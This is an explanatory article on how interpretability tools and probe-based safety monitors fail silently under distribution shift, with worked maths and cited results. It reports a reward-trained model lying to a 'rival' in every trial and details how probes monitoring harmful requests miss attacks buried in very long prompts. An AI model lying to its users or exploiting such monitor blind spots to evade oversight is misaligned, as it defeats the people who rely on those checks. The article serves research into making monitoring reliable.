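# How interpretability tools fail silently on inputs that break their built-in assumptions

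## What interpretability tools compute and when their failures are silent

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Engineers design the process that trains a large language model, but nobody writes down the steps by which the model answers a question. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers almost never understand these steps, which emerge during training. Researchers build interpretability tools to understand them better. A tool turns numbers from inside a running network into something a person can read, such as a score, a diagram or a sentence.

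Every interpretability tool depends on built-in assumptions about the inputs or the model, which must hold for the output to mean what the user thinks it means. For example, one assumption may be that new texts resemble the ones the tool was fitted on. Interpretability tools mostly do not check these assumptions. When one is false, the tool still returns a result in its usual format, and the user sees nothing wrong.

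### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In a typical small model, the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and a list of about 768 numbers represents each token in the text (*An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, 2024). The model first looks up each token's list. In models of this design, it then adds a second list for the token's position in the sequence.

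The lists pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in the case of GPT-3. Each layer has two parts. An attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part then works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the list it receives. It computes a new list of the same length and adds it on:

list after the layer = list before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

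The running total at each token is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out this view of the model in detail and compares the stream to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through it. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final token into a probability for every token in the vocabulary and draws the next token from those probabilities.

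An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer and one token position while processing an input. This list is a vector, or a point in a space with 768 dimensions, or tens of thousands in a large model. A 1,000-token document passing through 96 layers produces 96,000 activations, counting one per token after each layer. People can't interpret these vectors just by reading the numbers.

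### The main families of tools

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. A researcher collects texts with known labels, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, runs the model on them, records the activations and trains the probe to predict the labels. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a successful probe establishes only a correlation and that the model may not use the information the probe finds.

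A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels to closely reconstruct an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *DECODE* (2026), a study of how automated interpretation goes wrong, reports a typical dictionary size of 16,384 to 262,144 entries. Each entry is called a latent, and the SAE outputs each latent's strength on the given input, which is zero for most latents. After training, a person or another language model reads the texts on which a latent is strongest and writes a label for its meaning.

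Feature attribution scores each part of an input for its contribution to the output. Given a text and one of the model's predictions, it produces a score for each token, often shown as coloured highlighting. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes two common approaches. One deletes a token and measures how much the probability of the prediction falls. The other uses calculus to find how steeply the output responds to a small change in the list of numbers that represents the token.

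In activation patching, a researcher replaces part of a model's activation with a value from another run and observes the change in output. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If copying an activation from the Italian run into the French one moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, that activation carries something the answer depends on. The result gives information only about what differs between the two prompts, not about what they share, such as the fact that the answer has to be a city.

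A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a task. To find one, researchers choose a task, assemble example prompts, patch many components or connections, and diagram the ones that matter. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that most such analyses cover a single model, and often a single snapshot from its training.

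A verbaliser is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes verbalisers that take activations and a question in English and return an answer. The natural language autoencoders in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) need no question. One model writes a description of the activation, a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training brings the rebuilt activation closer to the original.

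### Silent and loud failures

*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) uses the term "silent failure" for a wrong prediction with a high confidence score. Many interpretability tools produce no confidence score, so we use the term slightly more broadly here, for a wrong or meaningless output that looks as normal and confident as a correct one. A loud failure alerts the user through an error message, a warning or an abstention (a refusal to answer).

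Conventional software can fail loudly in many ways. A compiler rejects a function that receives the wrong type of input, and other faults trigger warnings when the program runs. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) write in *Failing Loudly* that machine learning systems "tend to fail silently". *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) reports rates for both kinds of failure in small interactive programs that language models wrote to answer "what if" questions about data. Depending on the model, between 17.3 and 44.7 percent of the programs did not run, which any user would notice. Among the programs that displayed properly, between 35.5 and 81.9 percent contained at least one element that did not match the question, with no sign of the mismatch in the display.

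Interpretability tools fail silently by default because a fitted tool is a mathematical function that returns a value for every possible activation, including activations that no text has ever produced. For example, a probe with a constant of zero might compute a weighted sum of 2 on a typical positive review, which converts to a probability of 88 percent. An activation that points in the same direction but is ten times as long, far longer than any in the training data, gives a sum of 20 and a probability above 99.9999 percent, even though nobody has checked the probe's accuracy on such activations.

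An unusual activation can just as easily produce an ordinary score. A linear probe in 768 dimensions responds to movement along only one direction, so the activation can move any distance along the other 767 without changing the score. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) describe a closely related problem in image classifiers, where the standard confidence score barely responds to small changes at right angles to the direction in which confidence rises. Deployed systems that automatically accept confident predictions then pass the errors on.

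The other tools also always return a result. An SAE multiplies whatever vector it receives by its learned weights, so it always produces a list of latent strengths. Attribution by deletion and activation patching both compare two outputs, which always gives an answer. A circuit search returns the highest-scoring components, whether or not the model has a single mechanism for the task. A verbaliser has learned to write fluent English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an untrained copy of a model produced nonsense when they inserted an activation in place of a word, which was at least a visible sign of trouble. Their training procedure removed the nonsense, but they note that its reconstruction objective does not require the text to be related in meaning to the activation.

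A good test result is weak evidence of how a tool will perform on inputs that break its assumptions. Developers usually test a tool on held-out data and report an average, which describes activations from the same source as the training data. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a tool was fitted or tested on and those it is later used on. A single input or activation is out of distribution if it is unlike those the tool was fitted on. Many shifts do little harm, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, a shift can degrade performance by any amount, and that nobody can compute the new error rate directly without correct labels for the new data.

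There are often no correct labels against which to check an interpretability tool's output. *DECODE* lists the lack of any ground-truth explanation for an SAE's latents as a basic obstacle to diagnosing failures. Researchers rely on substitute measures, which can give conflicting results for the same explanation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem with verbalisers, whose descriptions of an activation can't be checked directly because nobody knows what the activation encodes. Users can then judge only whether an explanation is plausible, which is weak evidence that it is correct. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which people found convincing interpretations for arbitrarily chosen directions in activation space. In *LLMs Explain't* (2026), a method for reading properties from a model's internal features scored well even on random or corrupted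 features, and the researchers discovered the fault only when they added control tests.

How often such output misleads people is uncertain. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) draws on older research in which operators accepted wrong automated recommendations without looking for contrary evidence, but it did not test whether readers would believe the faulty explanations it studied.

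Designers can make some failures detectable by adding a warning signal, a quantity computed alongside the output to show when not to trust it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score AI outputs during training, flags patched activations that lie far from ordinary ones. But a warning signal is also a fitted function and can fail on the same inputs as the tool. Bungert and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on four kinds of medical image and found none that reliably prevented silent failures.

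Good calibration, meaning that stated confidence matches actual accuracy, does not solve the problem either. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence.

### Three ways an assumption breaks

The most familiar cause is a change in the inputs. A hospital may adopt a classifier trained on another hospital's images, which show the same diseases but were made with a different scanner. Similarly, someone may fit a probe on film reviews and run it on legal contracts. In principle, one can detect this kind of break without labels by testing whether the new inputs or activations come from the same distribution as the old ones.

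In other cases the input looks familiar but the correct answer has changed. Bungert and colleagues found skin lesions from a new clinic that were malignant but small, bright and round, like the benign lesions in the training data. The classifier placed them deep among the benign cases and reported high confidence. A probe can fail in the same way. If it is trained to detect lies, and every lie in its training data comes from a character in a story, it may learn to recognise fiction instead. An honest character will then produce an activation in the region that corresponded to lies during training. A measure of unfamiliarity cannot catch this error, because the activation resembles those in the training data, so someone has to obtain fresh labels and compare them with the probe's output.

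A tool can also create the unfamiliar state itself, even when the user's data are ordinary. Deleting words for feature attribution can leave a string that no one would write, and Ferrando and colleagues list the resulting out-of-distribution predictions among the method's weaknesses. For activation patching, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Each activation has only two numbers, and the normal activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but a patch that combines the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is outside the disc, √2 (about 1.41) from the origin.

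Both original activations were normal, but their combination falls outside the disc. According to Grant and colleagues, patching enough pairs will eventually produce a combination outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes. This does not always invalidate the conclusion, because later layers may not use the part that changed. Detecting the departure requires a check on the edited activation, since a check on the user's prompts would find nothing wrong.

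The table below lists the main built-in assumptions. One is stationarity, meaning that the statistics of a sequence are the same at every position.

| Tool | Built-in assumption | An input that breaks it | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | New texts resemble the training dataset | A legal contract, after training on film reviews | A confident probability |
| Probe | Long texts behave like short ones | A conversation many times longer than any training text | An ordinary score at every token |
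| Sparse autoencoder | Stationarity | The first token of a text | A normal list of latents |
| Sparse autoencoder | The dictionary covers the concepts present | Chat transcripts, after training on web pages | Familiar latents with familiar labels |
| Feature attribution | The model treats altered inputs like natural ones | A sentence that makes no sense with a word missing | A score for every word |
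| Activation patching | The model could reach the edited activation by itself | Two prompts whose activations do not combine naturally | A clear change in output |
| Circuit | One mechanism per task | A prompt the model solves by another route | The same tidy diagram |
| Verbaliser | The words reflect what the activation encodes | An activation unlike those in training | A fluent, specific description |

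## Probes trained on one dataset and read on another

A linear probe gives an activation x the score s = w · x + b₀. To compute w · x, it multiplies each number in x by the corresponding learned weight in w and adds the products. It then adds the constant b₀. The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts the score into a probability.

Researchers usually choose the weights by logistic regression. With labels y of +1 and −1, this method minimizes the average of the loss log(1 + e^(−ys)) over the training examples, usually with a penalty on large weights. Confident mistakes produce a large loss. On a positive example, a score s of −8 gives a loss of about 8, while a score of +8 gives a loss close to 0.

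A simpler method needs no optimisation. It averages the activations of each class and uses the difference between the two averages as the weights:

w = mean of the positive activations − mean of the negative activations

The constant places the decision boundary halfway between the two means. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compared the two methods on true and false statements. In the larger models tested, the difference-of-means direction classified new datasets about as well as logistic regression, and shifting activations along it usually had a greater effect on whether the model labelled a statement true or false.

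Both methods find whatever separates the two labelled groups. Using them to measure one named concept in new texts requires two assumptions. The single-concept assumption is that only the target concept separates the groups in the training data. The same-direction assumption is that the concept lies along the same direction in the new data. Both assumptions also apply to probes that read SAE latents instead of raw activations.

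### When two concepts coincide in training

A small example shows what happens when the single-concept assumption is false. Suppose every activation consists of two numbers, (a, 3b), where a and b are concepts that can each be +1 or −1. A researcher wants a probe for a. In the training data the two concepts always agree, so every activation is either (1, 3) or (−1, −3). The difference between the class means is (2, 6), which points in the direction (1, 3). The midpoint between the means is the origin, so the constant is zero. With w = (1, 3), the training scores are:

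- for a = b = +1: 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10
- for a = b = −1: 1 × (−1) + 3 × (−3) = −10

The probe classifies every training example correctly, and every held-out example from the same source. But a text with a = +1 and b = −1 has activation (1, −3) and scores 1 − 9 = −8, so the probe wrongly classifies a as −1. It gives a probability of about 0.03 percent that a is +1, compared with 0.005 percent for a real negative from the training data, and no sensible confidence threshold would separate the two. The new activation also has the same length as the training activations, so a length check would not flag it.

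For any input, the score is a + 9b, so this probe for a mostly measures b. Logistic regression with the usual penalty picks the same direction, because nothing in the training data distinguishes the two concepts. The remedy is training data in which one concept sometimes appears without the other. If all four combinations of a and b are equally common, b averages out within each class, the class means become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the probe measures a alone.

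In an early example, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained small neural-network probes on the activations of LLaMA 30B to recognise true statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. On scientific facts, a topic left out of training, the probes were 81 to 83 percent accurate, depending on the layer. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37 to 41 percent, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts to only 53 to 60 percent.

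Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes were probably detecting some other property that coincides with truth in simple statements. They listed candidates such as "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed". A probe that detected any of these would have scored well on the original test data.

Marks and Tegmark proposed close association as another candidate. Paris and France are closely associated both in "The city of Paris is in France", which is true, and in "The city of Paris is not in France", which is false. They measured something similar in LLaMA-2-70B, where the probability the model gave to a sentence about a city had a correlation of 0.85 with the sentence's truth, but −0.63 when the sentences contained "not". A feature like this corresponds to b in the example. As the example would suggest, probes trained on statements together with their opposites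 generalised better.

Negation is now mostly a problem of the past. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) reported a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94 percent accuracy. But researchers can only balance training data for confusions that someone has thought of.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reproduces the (a, 3b) problem almost exactly in real language models. In the experiment, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. A probe trained only on conversations with allies therefore gets the same labels whether it is meant to read the true bit or the answer the model should give, even though the two always differ in conversations with rivals.

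The study measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking is exactly reversed. After reward training, a version of Gemma-2-9B lied to the rival in every trial. On those trials, the probe fitted on ally conversations had a final-layer AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The true bit could therefore still be read from the activations, although someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model had stopped representing it.

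The training data don't determine which concept a probe will follow, and ordinary validation doesn't reveal which one it has followed. In a related experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly. On the same rival conversations, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. The overlap in labels doesn't always lead to a reversal. In two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the ally-fitted probes still scored 0.815 and 0.969.

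There are two reasons to be cautious about the perfect score of the probe fitted on both kinds of conversation. It had about twice as many training examples, and it may be reading a stored copy of the prompt, since the prompt states the bit. Fitting such a probe also requires labelled examples of deception, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may not have.

### Does the direction stay the same?

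Even after a researcher has ruled out every rival concept in the training data, the probe can still fail on another dataset if the model represents the target concept differently there.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on each of seven datasets to predict whether a model's answer was correct, then tested each probe on the other datasets. Probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but those for biology and mathematics mostly worked only on their own kind of question. To see why, they compared the probes' weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. Most pairs were below 0.5, while two general-knowledge datasets that transferred well to each other were above 0.7.

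"Orthogonal" in the title is somewhat overstated, since a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional activation space would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Still, probes trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh did substantially worse than probes trained on the seventh itself.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a more optimistic result. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) transferred well to the other four. These probes almost entirely failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lying, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with the user. They also failed when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against what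 the user expected and counted as a lie. A probe trained on this last dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth, which is worse than chance.

A single probe trained on all the domains performed well on each of them. Ying and colleagues infer that some directions in a model encode truth in general, that others encode it only in certain domains, and that a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of the two.

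This fits the results of Azizian and colleagues better than the two titles suggest. The successful joint probe was trained on labelled examples from every domain on which it was tested. When Azizian and colleagues included all seven datasets in training, their probe also performed nearly as well as the specialised ones. Neither result shows that a probe trained on varied data will work on a domain missing from that data. A direction that works everywhere may exist, but a researcher with data from only some domains can't be sure of finding it.

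A probe's performance can also drop when the model changes. Probes that Ying and colleagues trained on ordinary kinds of truth reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama-70B, but 0.62 in the chat version, which has been further trained to act as an assistant.

It would help to know in advance whether a probe will transfer. Ying and colleagues found a measure that predicts it almost perfectly, accounting for 98 percent of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56 percent for ordinary cosine similarity. For probe directions w₁ and w₂, and the covariance matrix Σ of the activations in the test data, it is:

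similarity = (w₁ᵀ Σ w₂) / √((w₁ᵀ Σ w₁)(w₂ᵀ Σ w₂))

The covariance matrix gives little weight to directions along which the activations barely vary. The formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes its success less surprising. Its use as a warning is limited because one of the two probes has to be trained on labelled examples from the new domain, and anyone who has those examples can measure the old probe's errors directly.

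### How performance falls as the data change

Researchers have published conflicting claims about whether probes transfer, partly because they test probes in different ways. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) surveyed recent work in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* and found that no two papers used the same combination of shifted test sets, and that more than half tried only one kind of shift. They built a common framework, ProbeDrift, and used it to train over 2,000 probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct.

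ProbeDrift has six test datasets. Three have short answers, averaging about two words, and three have long ones, averaging about 37. For each test dataset, the researchers trained probes in five settings, always on 1,800 examples:

- **Same dataset:** the test dataset's own training examples.
- **Leave-one-out:** a mixture of nine other datasets, some of which involve the same task.
- **One dataset, same task:** for example, medical questions when the test is on general science questions.
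- **Several datasets, different task:** for example, three sets of summaries when the test is on questions.
- **One dataset, different task:** for example, only summaries of chat conversations.

They score each probe by its prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). Imagine discarding the model's answers one at a time, starting with those the probe considers least reliable, and plotting the average correctness of the answers that remain. A good probe discards bad answers early, so the curve rises quickly and the area under it is large. The PRR compares this area with the areas for random and perfect discarding:

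PRR = (area for the probe − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order)

If random order gives an area of 0.60, perfect order 0.90 and the probe 0.75, the PRR is 0.15/0.30, or 0.5. A PRR of 0 means the probe does no better than chance, and a negative PRR means it does worse.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The two probes read activations from the middle layer and the final layer. The sequence probability, which is the probability the model assigned to its answer, is a baseline that needs no training.

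| Training data | Short answers: middle-layer probe | Short answers: final-layer probe | Short answers: sequence probability | Long answers: middle-layer probe | Long answers: sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
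| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the middle-layer probe beats the baseline only when it is trained on data from the test dataset. Under every shift it falls to between 0.26 and 0.46, while the baseline stays at 0.57 because it needs no training. Of the eleven probing methods that Stacey and colleagues tested on short answers, only one beat the baseline under any shift. That method, a hybrid that includes the sequence probability, scored 0.59 in the leave-one-out setting. The middle-layer probe for Gemma-2-9B also fell under shift, from 0.58 to between 0.11 and 0.35, against a baseline of 0.64.

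Long answers are a harder case. The middle-layer probe falls from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12, and the sequence probability is already no better than chance, so the user has no simple alternative.

The middle-layer probe in the table is a four-layer neural network, but the extra layers did not make it fragile. In a smaller comparison averaged over the two models, a linear probe trained by gradient descent scored 0.26 after training on a different task, and the neural network scored 0.25. Linear probes fitted by an exact formula did worse, scoring 0.05 without any penalty on large weights.

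Performance was lower after training on one dataset from the same task than after training on a different task, so the five settings don't form a clean scale. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that each setting changes several things at once, including topic, difficulty, variety and answer length. The main results also come from a single random seed. In a check with five seeds on three datasets, the middle-layer probe's scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.05. That is too small to explain the overall fall, but large enough that small differences between the shifted settings may be noise.

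### The information remains but its meaning changes

Stacey and colleagues found that the relationship between the model's activations and correctness changed between datasets. The activations did not simply contain less information about correctness on some datasets, because linear probes could still perform well when trained and tested within each dataset separately.

They illustrated this by projecting middle-layer activations onto two directions chosen to predict correctness in the training data. For trivia questions, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.54 with actual correctness when the training data came from the same dataset, and 0.27 when it came from a different task. For biomedical questions with long answers, the correlation fell from 0.35 to −0.09. The (a, 3b) example has the same structure, since the activation (1, −3) still contains the correct value of a but the weights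 (1, 3) no longer extract it.

More training data of the same kind may not help much. The middle-layer probe, trained on one task and tested on another, scored 0.30 with the original training set, 0.17 with twice as many examples, and 0.32 with four times as many.

Some design choices had little effect on a probe's score on its own dataset but a large effect when the probe was trained on a different task. Averaged over two models and three datasets, a probe on the middle layer scored 0.58 on its own dataset and one on the final layer scored 0.52. After training on a different task, the scores were 0.25 and −0.05. A probe that read the average activation over all the tokens in an answer scored 0.58 on familiar data, and one that read only the last token scored 0.57. On a different task, they scored 0.25 and 0.09. A developer who compares designs on held-out data from the training source would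 see little reason to prefer the more robust one, and many published methods use the final layer.

The results for long answers also depend on the measure of correctness. The main experiments use AlignScore, which automatically measures an answer's factual consistency with a reference answer. When Stacey and colleagues instead used a language model as the judge for both training and testing, on one dataset of long answers, the score fell from 0.69 to 0.31 in the leave-one-out setting and to 0.46 after training on a different task. These are large drops, but both scores are still far above chance. In a small check against human preferences on news summaries, the language-model judge agreed with the human somewhat more often than AlignScore did, though the sample was too small to show which is better. The near-zero scores in the table may therefore partly reflect a poor measure of correctness.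 The drop on short answers is better supported, since it appeared under all four measures they tried.

### Shifts that probes survive

Since ProbeDrift changes several things at once, it can't show which of them causes the drop in performance. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) varied them separately. They trained linear probes on four models to recognise correct answers to medical exam questions written in textbook style. Moving to unfamiliar medical specialties reduced AUROC by only about 0.03. Rewriting the questions as clinical notes, patient questions or casual internet prose reduced it by about 0.10 on average. Moving to two other collections of exam questions reduced it by 0.12 and 0.21.

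Nothing visible in the questions easily explains the larger of those two losses. Mishra and colleagues rewrote some of the questions in the format of the training questions and found that format did not account for the drop. They suggest that the probe partly detects something about how a dataset is put together. Their comparison may slightly overstate the probe's performance across writing styles, because for each style they reported the layer that did best on the test questions, but they kept the layer fixed when they changed the collection.

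AUROC also measures only how the scores are ranked. These probes' probabilities were badly calibrated, so a probe could still rank answers fairly well in a new style while giving misleading confidence levels.

The best evidence for transfer comes from a narrower task. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) studied binding errors, in which a model mixes up which item goes with which. Each prompt listed eight names, each with an action word, followed by 64 random tokens as a distraction. The model had to give the word paired with one of the names. A linear probe was used to predict the correct word from the activation at the end of the prompt. When the model answered incorrectly, the probe often still identified the right word.

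This makes disagreement between probe and model a useful sign of error. Ravulapalli and colleagues use the probe's confidence as the score and make it negative when the probe and model disagree. Across 16 models, this score detected errors better than the model's own confidence by an average of 0.079 AUROC. The probe's confidence alone gave almost no advantage (0.003).

They then froze the probes for six models and changed the prompts in three ways, one at a time: new names and action words, a new kind of distracting text, and a different amount of distracting text. The probes still outperformed the model's own confidence for all six models under each change, by an average of 0.100, compared with 0.120 on the unchanged prompts.

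The task's design probably helps explain why. Each prompt pairs names and words at random, so the probe can't succeed by learning which names usually go with which words. This removes one obvious way for the single-concept assumption to fail. The changes also kept the same task, whereas ProbeDrift's harder settings replaced question answering with summarisation. The 0.100 figure is a difference between two detectors. It would stay positive if both became worse by the same amount, so it doesn't show that the frozen probe detected errors as reliably as before.

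The probes did worse when prompts changed in two ways at once. With new distracting text plus either new vocabulary or a different amount of distraction, the frozen probe still outperformed the model's own confidence in five of the six models. In the sixth, OLMoE-1B-7B, the probe did worse than the model's own confidence, by 0.081 and 0.149. That model had also shown the smallest advantage for the probe on unchanged prompts, 0.018.

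## Probes trained on short text and run on long text

When Ravulapalli and colleagues changed the amount of distracting text in their prompts, their probes kept working. Each probe read a single activation at the end of the prompt, so the prompt's length did not enter the calculation. A monitor that looks for harmful requests can't work this way, because the request may be anywhere in the text. It has to score every token, combine the scores into one number using a formula called the aggregation rule, and compare that number with a threshold.

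Developers often fit the probe and choose its threshold on short texts. Using it on long texts relies on the fixed-context-length assumption, that a combined score means the same thing whatever the length of the text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this assumption most directly in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They trained probes on short prompts and ran them on prompts of about 900,000 tokens.

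### Five aggregation rules

Let s_j be the probe's score for token j in a text of n tokens. The mean rule averages all the scores:

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

It works at every length only if relevant tokens make up about the same share of a long text as of a short one.

The attention-weighted rule also takes an average, but some tokens count for more than others:

S = (a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ) / (a₁ + … + aₙ), where a_j = exp(q · x_j)

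Here x_j is the activation at token j, and q is a vector trained to give informative tokens large weights. For the rule to work on long text, those weights must exceed the combined weight of all the other tokens, however many there are.

The maximum rule keeps only the highest score:

S = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

Adding harmless text can't lower this score. But to avoid a false positive, every token in a harmless text must score below the threshold, and a longer text has more tokens that might exceed it.

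The other two rules are compromises, which average over a short stretch of text and then take the maximum. Kramár and colleagues credit the exponential moving average to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, and describe it as an attempt to make probes work better on long text. It updates a running value at each token and reports the highest value reached:

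E₀ = 0, E_j = αs_j + (1 − α)E_{j−1}, S = max(E₁, …, Eₙ)

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast old scores fade. When it is 0.5, the last seven tokens carry more than 99 percent of the weight. The rolling-window rule instead averages the last w tokens and ignores everything earlier:

S = the maximum over t of (s_{t−w+1} + … + s_t) / w

Both compromises work on text of any length if relevant tokens are close together and high-scoring harmless tokens are isolated. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a monitor for harmful model outputs that averages token scores over a window during training, because otherwise one token with a spuriously high score could cause a whole text to be flagged.

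The amount of smoothing can determine whether one high-scoring harmless token causes a false positive. Suppose the threshold is zero, the token scores +6 and its neighbours score −1. An exponential moving average with α = 0.5 rises to 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5, which crosses the threshold, but the average over a ten-token window is only (6 − 9)/10 = −0.3.

### Dilution and accumulation

The mean rule fails on long text through dilution. Suppose fifty relevant tokens score +6 each and all other tokens score −1. In a 100-token text, the mean is

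(50 × 6 − 50 × 1) / 100 = +2.5

and in a 100,000-token text it is

(50 × 6 − 99,950 × 1) / 100,000 ≈ −1.0

With a threshold of zero, the probe misses the request in texts longer than 350 tokens. Lowering the threshold helps little. A text with no relevant tokens scores exactly −1, so the gap between a harmful text and a harmless one shrinks from 3.5 at 100 tokens to 0.0035 at 100,000. Ordinary differences between documents could easily hide a gap that small.

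With attention weights, the probe still fails, but only on longer texts. If each relevant token gets 100 times the weight of any other token, the combined score is +5.9 in the 100-token text and −0.7 in the 100,000-token text, and the verdict now flips at about 30,000 tokens. At 900,000 tokens, the relevant tokens would need about 3,000 times the weight of the others to keep the verdict from flipping. Training on short texts does almost nothing to push the probe toward such extreme weights, because raising the ratio from 100 to 3,000 in the 100-token text only changes the score from 5.93 to 6.00.

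The maximum rule has the opposite problem, since its false alarms accumulate. Suppose each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n tokens does so is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 1 percent for a 1,000-token text, 63 percent for 100,000 tokens and above 99.9 percent for 900,000. To keep the chance at 1 percent for the longest texts, the rate per token would have to fall to about 1 in 90 million. A higher threshold could achieve that, but the probe would also miss more harmful requests.

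A rolling window greatly reduces accumulation. If false firings score +6 and all other tokens score −1, the average over a ten-token window is positive only when the window contains at least two false firings. Assuming independence as before, the chance of this happening anywhere in 900,000 tokens is about 0.08 percent. The true figure would be higher, because real errors tend to cluster when neighbouring tokens come from the same passage.

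### The Gemini experiment

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on 3,175 short prompts, in which the single-turn attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens. For each probe design, they trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on a validation set of short prompts. They also used this set to choose the threshold, counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

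Long prompts appeared only in the test. To make harmless ones, the researchers took ordinary coding requests and added public code repositories on related subjects until each prompt was close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. They made harmful ones in a similar way, placing a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. After they removed requests that matched the training data, 436 long harmful prompts remained. The test also had 812 long harmless prompts.

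The table gives the results in percent. A head is one set of learned weights, and a probe with several heads adds up their outputs. "Flagged" refers to harmless prompts.

| Probe | Missed, short | Missed, long | Flagged, short | Flagged, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69 | 99.13 | 1.05 | 0.5 |
| Linear, moving average | 11.37 | 1.73 | 1.01 | 13.55 |
| Attention-weighted | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
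| Attention-weighted in training, maximum in use | 8.35 | 0.0 | 1.88 | 43.97 |
| Maximum, 10 heads | 15.31 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 7.76 |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.51 | 0.0 | 1.12 | 82.14 |
| Rolling window | 8.58 | 3.03 | 0.7 | 1.23 |
| Attention-weighted, long texts in training | 9.40 | 1.34 | 0.6 | 1.17 |

The mean probe misses about one in seven harmful requests in short text and nearly all of them in long text. The attention-weighted probe does only slightly better on long text, where it missed 87.88 percent of the attacks and flagged none of the harmless texts, as expected from dilution. At one point Kramár and colleagues write that this probe triggers too often on long inputs, which contradicts their own results.

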